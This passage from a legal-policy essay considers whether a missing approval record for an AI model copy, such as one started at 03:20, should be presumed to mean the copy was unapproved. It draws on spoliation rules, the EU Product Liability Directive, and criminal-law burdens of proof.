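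| Losing the record is an offence | Proof of reasonable care, if the rule allows that defence | Penalty for the lost hour; no finding about the copy |

Under the third rule alone, a company could gain by losing records if the penalty is too small. Suppose the penalty is $1 million for an unapproved copy and $10,000 for a missing record. A company that finds an unapproved copy in its log could save $990,000 by deleting the log. Legislators could prevent this by making the two penalties similar, but that would be harsh on a company whose disk had failed. They could instead combine the second and third rules, so that a company that loses a record pays a modest penalty and the copy is presumed to be unapproved.

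These rules apply only to copies that somebody can show existed. If neither the company's logs nor the cloud provider's records included the 03:20 start, the authority would not know there was an approval to ask for.

### Sanctions for lost evidence

Courts can also penalize a party that loses evidence. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit it was in or could anticipate. The judge first asks whether the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information, and whether anything else can replace it. If the company still had the signed token for the 03:20 start, the lost log would matter little.

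If nothing can replace the information and its loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order only what is necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the agency tell the jury about the lost hour. Severe sanctions require a finding that the party intended to keep the information from its opponent, and even extreme carelessness is not enough. With that finding, the judge may presume that the information was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the party.

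The date of the loss therefore matters. Suppose a storage failure destroyed the grant log on 12 May, eight days before the investigator's first letter arrived. The company probably had no reason to expect a lawsuit then, so Rule 37(e) would not apply. If an automatic deletion program erased the log on 25 May because nobody had switched it off, the judge could repair the harm, but she couldn't presume that the 03:20 start lacked a grant. She could presume this if an engineer deleted the log that day to hide what he had seen in it.

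A law requiring the company to keep grant logs would not necessarily change the first result. The committee that drafted the current Rule 37(e) explained in 2015 that a separate legal duty to keep information doesn't automatically create a duty to preserve it for a particular lawsuit. If a legislature wanted a missing approval record to count against a developer in court, it would have to write that into the copying rule.

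Courts do sometimes find intent. In litigation over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had let employees' chat messages disappear after 24 hours, intending to prevent their use in court. He told the jury in Epic Games' case that it could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic. But his finding came after years of litigation and evidence about how employees had used the chats, and an agency investigating one hour of a server log would rarely have anything comparable.

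### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon give European courts a stronger tool, but only for people whom a product has harmed. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person can claim for injury, damage to private property, or the loss of data that she did not use professionally. A regulator can't use the directive to enforce a rule on copies.

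The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to disprove this.

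Suppose the copy that started at 03:20 gave a customer dangerous advice about medication and he was hurt. He asks for the start and grant logs, hoping to show that the company had lost control of which versions it was running. The company hands over the start log and explains that it lost the grant log in a storage failure. The disclosure duty covers evidence at the company's disposal, which probably doesn't include a log it no longer has. A court might therefore apply the presumption to a company that refused to disclose a log but not to one that had lost it.

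The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered, which may fill part of this gap. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a product without the logging functions that EU or national law requires. Once Article 12 applies, a high-risk system that cannot generate logs could be presumed defective. The presumption might not cover a system that generated logs the company later lost.

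Courts can also presume a defect or its causal link to the damage if the claimant shows that it is likely and the case's technical complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove. None of these presumptions concerns approval, since a properly approved copy can still be defective and the unapproved copies on East-2 may have had no defects.

### Should a missing record count against the developer?

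The best argument for a presumption against the developer when records are missing is that the developer controls them. It chooses what to log, where to store the log and how many duplicates to keep, while an authority usually arrives weeks later. It can easily protect itself by archiving each token after use. If a missing record helps the developer, careful companies are worse off than careless ones, because only the careful ones have logs that can be used against them.

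Blycha and colleagues consider the related question of whether anyone who deploys an AI agent should be strictly liable for it, meaning liable without proof of fault. They warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all unless they can manage and insure the risk. A presumption would create the same problem to a lesser degree, since a developer can avoid it by keeping good records.

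The presumption is hardest to defend in criminal cases, where someone could go to prison. An engineer accused of starting an unapproved copy doesn't control his employer's grant log, just as the sub-postmasters didn't control Horizon. American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The European Convention on Human Rights requires presumptions against the accused to stay within reasonable limits.

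American drug law offers a compromise. A doctor accused of prescribing illegally must first produce some evidence that the prescription was authorized. The prosecution must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she knowingly or intentionally prescribed without authorization, as the Supreme Court held in *Ruan v. United States* (2022). A criminal rule on AI copies could work the same way, and a legislature could reserve the full presumption for civil penalties against companies.

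**Accidental loss.** One disk failure can erase the records of many starts. A company that starts 5,000 copies a day would lose the records of about 200 starts if an hour of data were missing, and treating them all as violations would be unreasonable. The developer should be able to rebut the presumption with a backup, a signed token or an outside checkpoint. It also seems fair to consider when the company disclosed the loss. A company that reports a missing hour the next morning, before anyone has asked, is much more believable than one that discovers the gap after receiving an investigator's letter.

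Smaller companies often lack the staff to document their controls. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that offer an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. It reports that most mid-market companies have rules for retaining records, but often cannot prove that the rules cover a particular AI system or that anybody knows how to retrieve its logs. A presumption would seriously harm these companies, even if they had approved every copy.

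Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because they can run dangerous models too. The European Union's 2026 regulation gives smaller firms simpler documentation forms and lower maximum fines but leaves the logging duties in place. A copying rule could also let a small company rely on its cloud provider's records. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility for managing AI agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. If the provider had to log every start and store the approval's hash, the small company would have to keep only the approval.

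Longer retention affects employees' privacy, because the company holds information about who worked at night and who approved what for longer. A rule about copies doesn't require keeping customers' conversations, which are far more sensitive. An investigator needs the approver's identity, the account that ordered each start, and technical details such as the hash of the weights. Zhao recommends that an outside record contain only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on who can read it and for how long. A company that mixed its start log with chat transcripts would find it harder both to retain the records and to protect privacy.

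Storing the records is cheap. At one kilobyte per entry, 5,000 starts a day produce about 1.8 gigabytes a year. The larger expenses are changing the control software so that it refuses to start a copy without a grant, paying an outside service to hold checkpoints, and checking regularly that the records can still be read. Large developers could easily afford this, and they would have to do most of it anyway to enforce a limit of 40 copies, so being able to prove compliance later would probably add only a modest cost.

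A rebuttable presumption seems justified in civil cases against companies that run powerful models, as long as the law tells them in advance which records to keep and for how long. Six months is too short if the authority has five years to bring a case. Under such a law, the company would have a fair chance to produce the token or a backup for the 03:20 start. If it had neither, it would have to pay even though someone may well have approved the start. That would be unjust in the individual case, but the company could have avoided it by keeping a second copy of a very small file.
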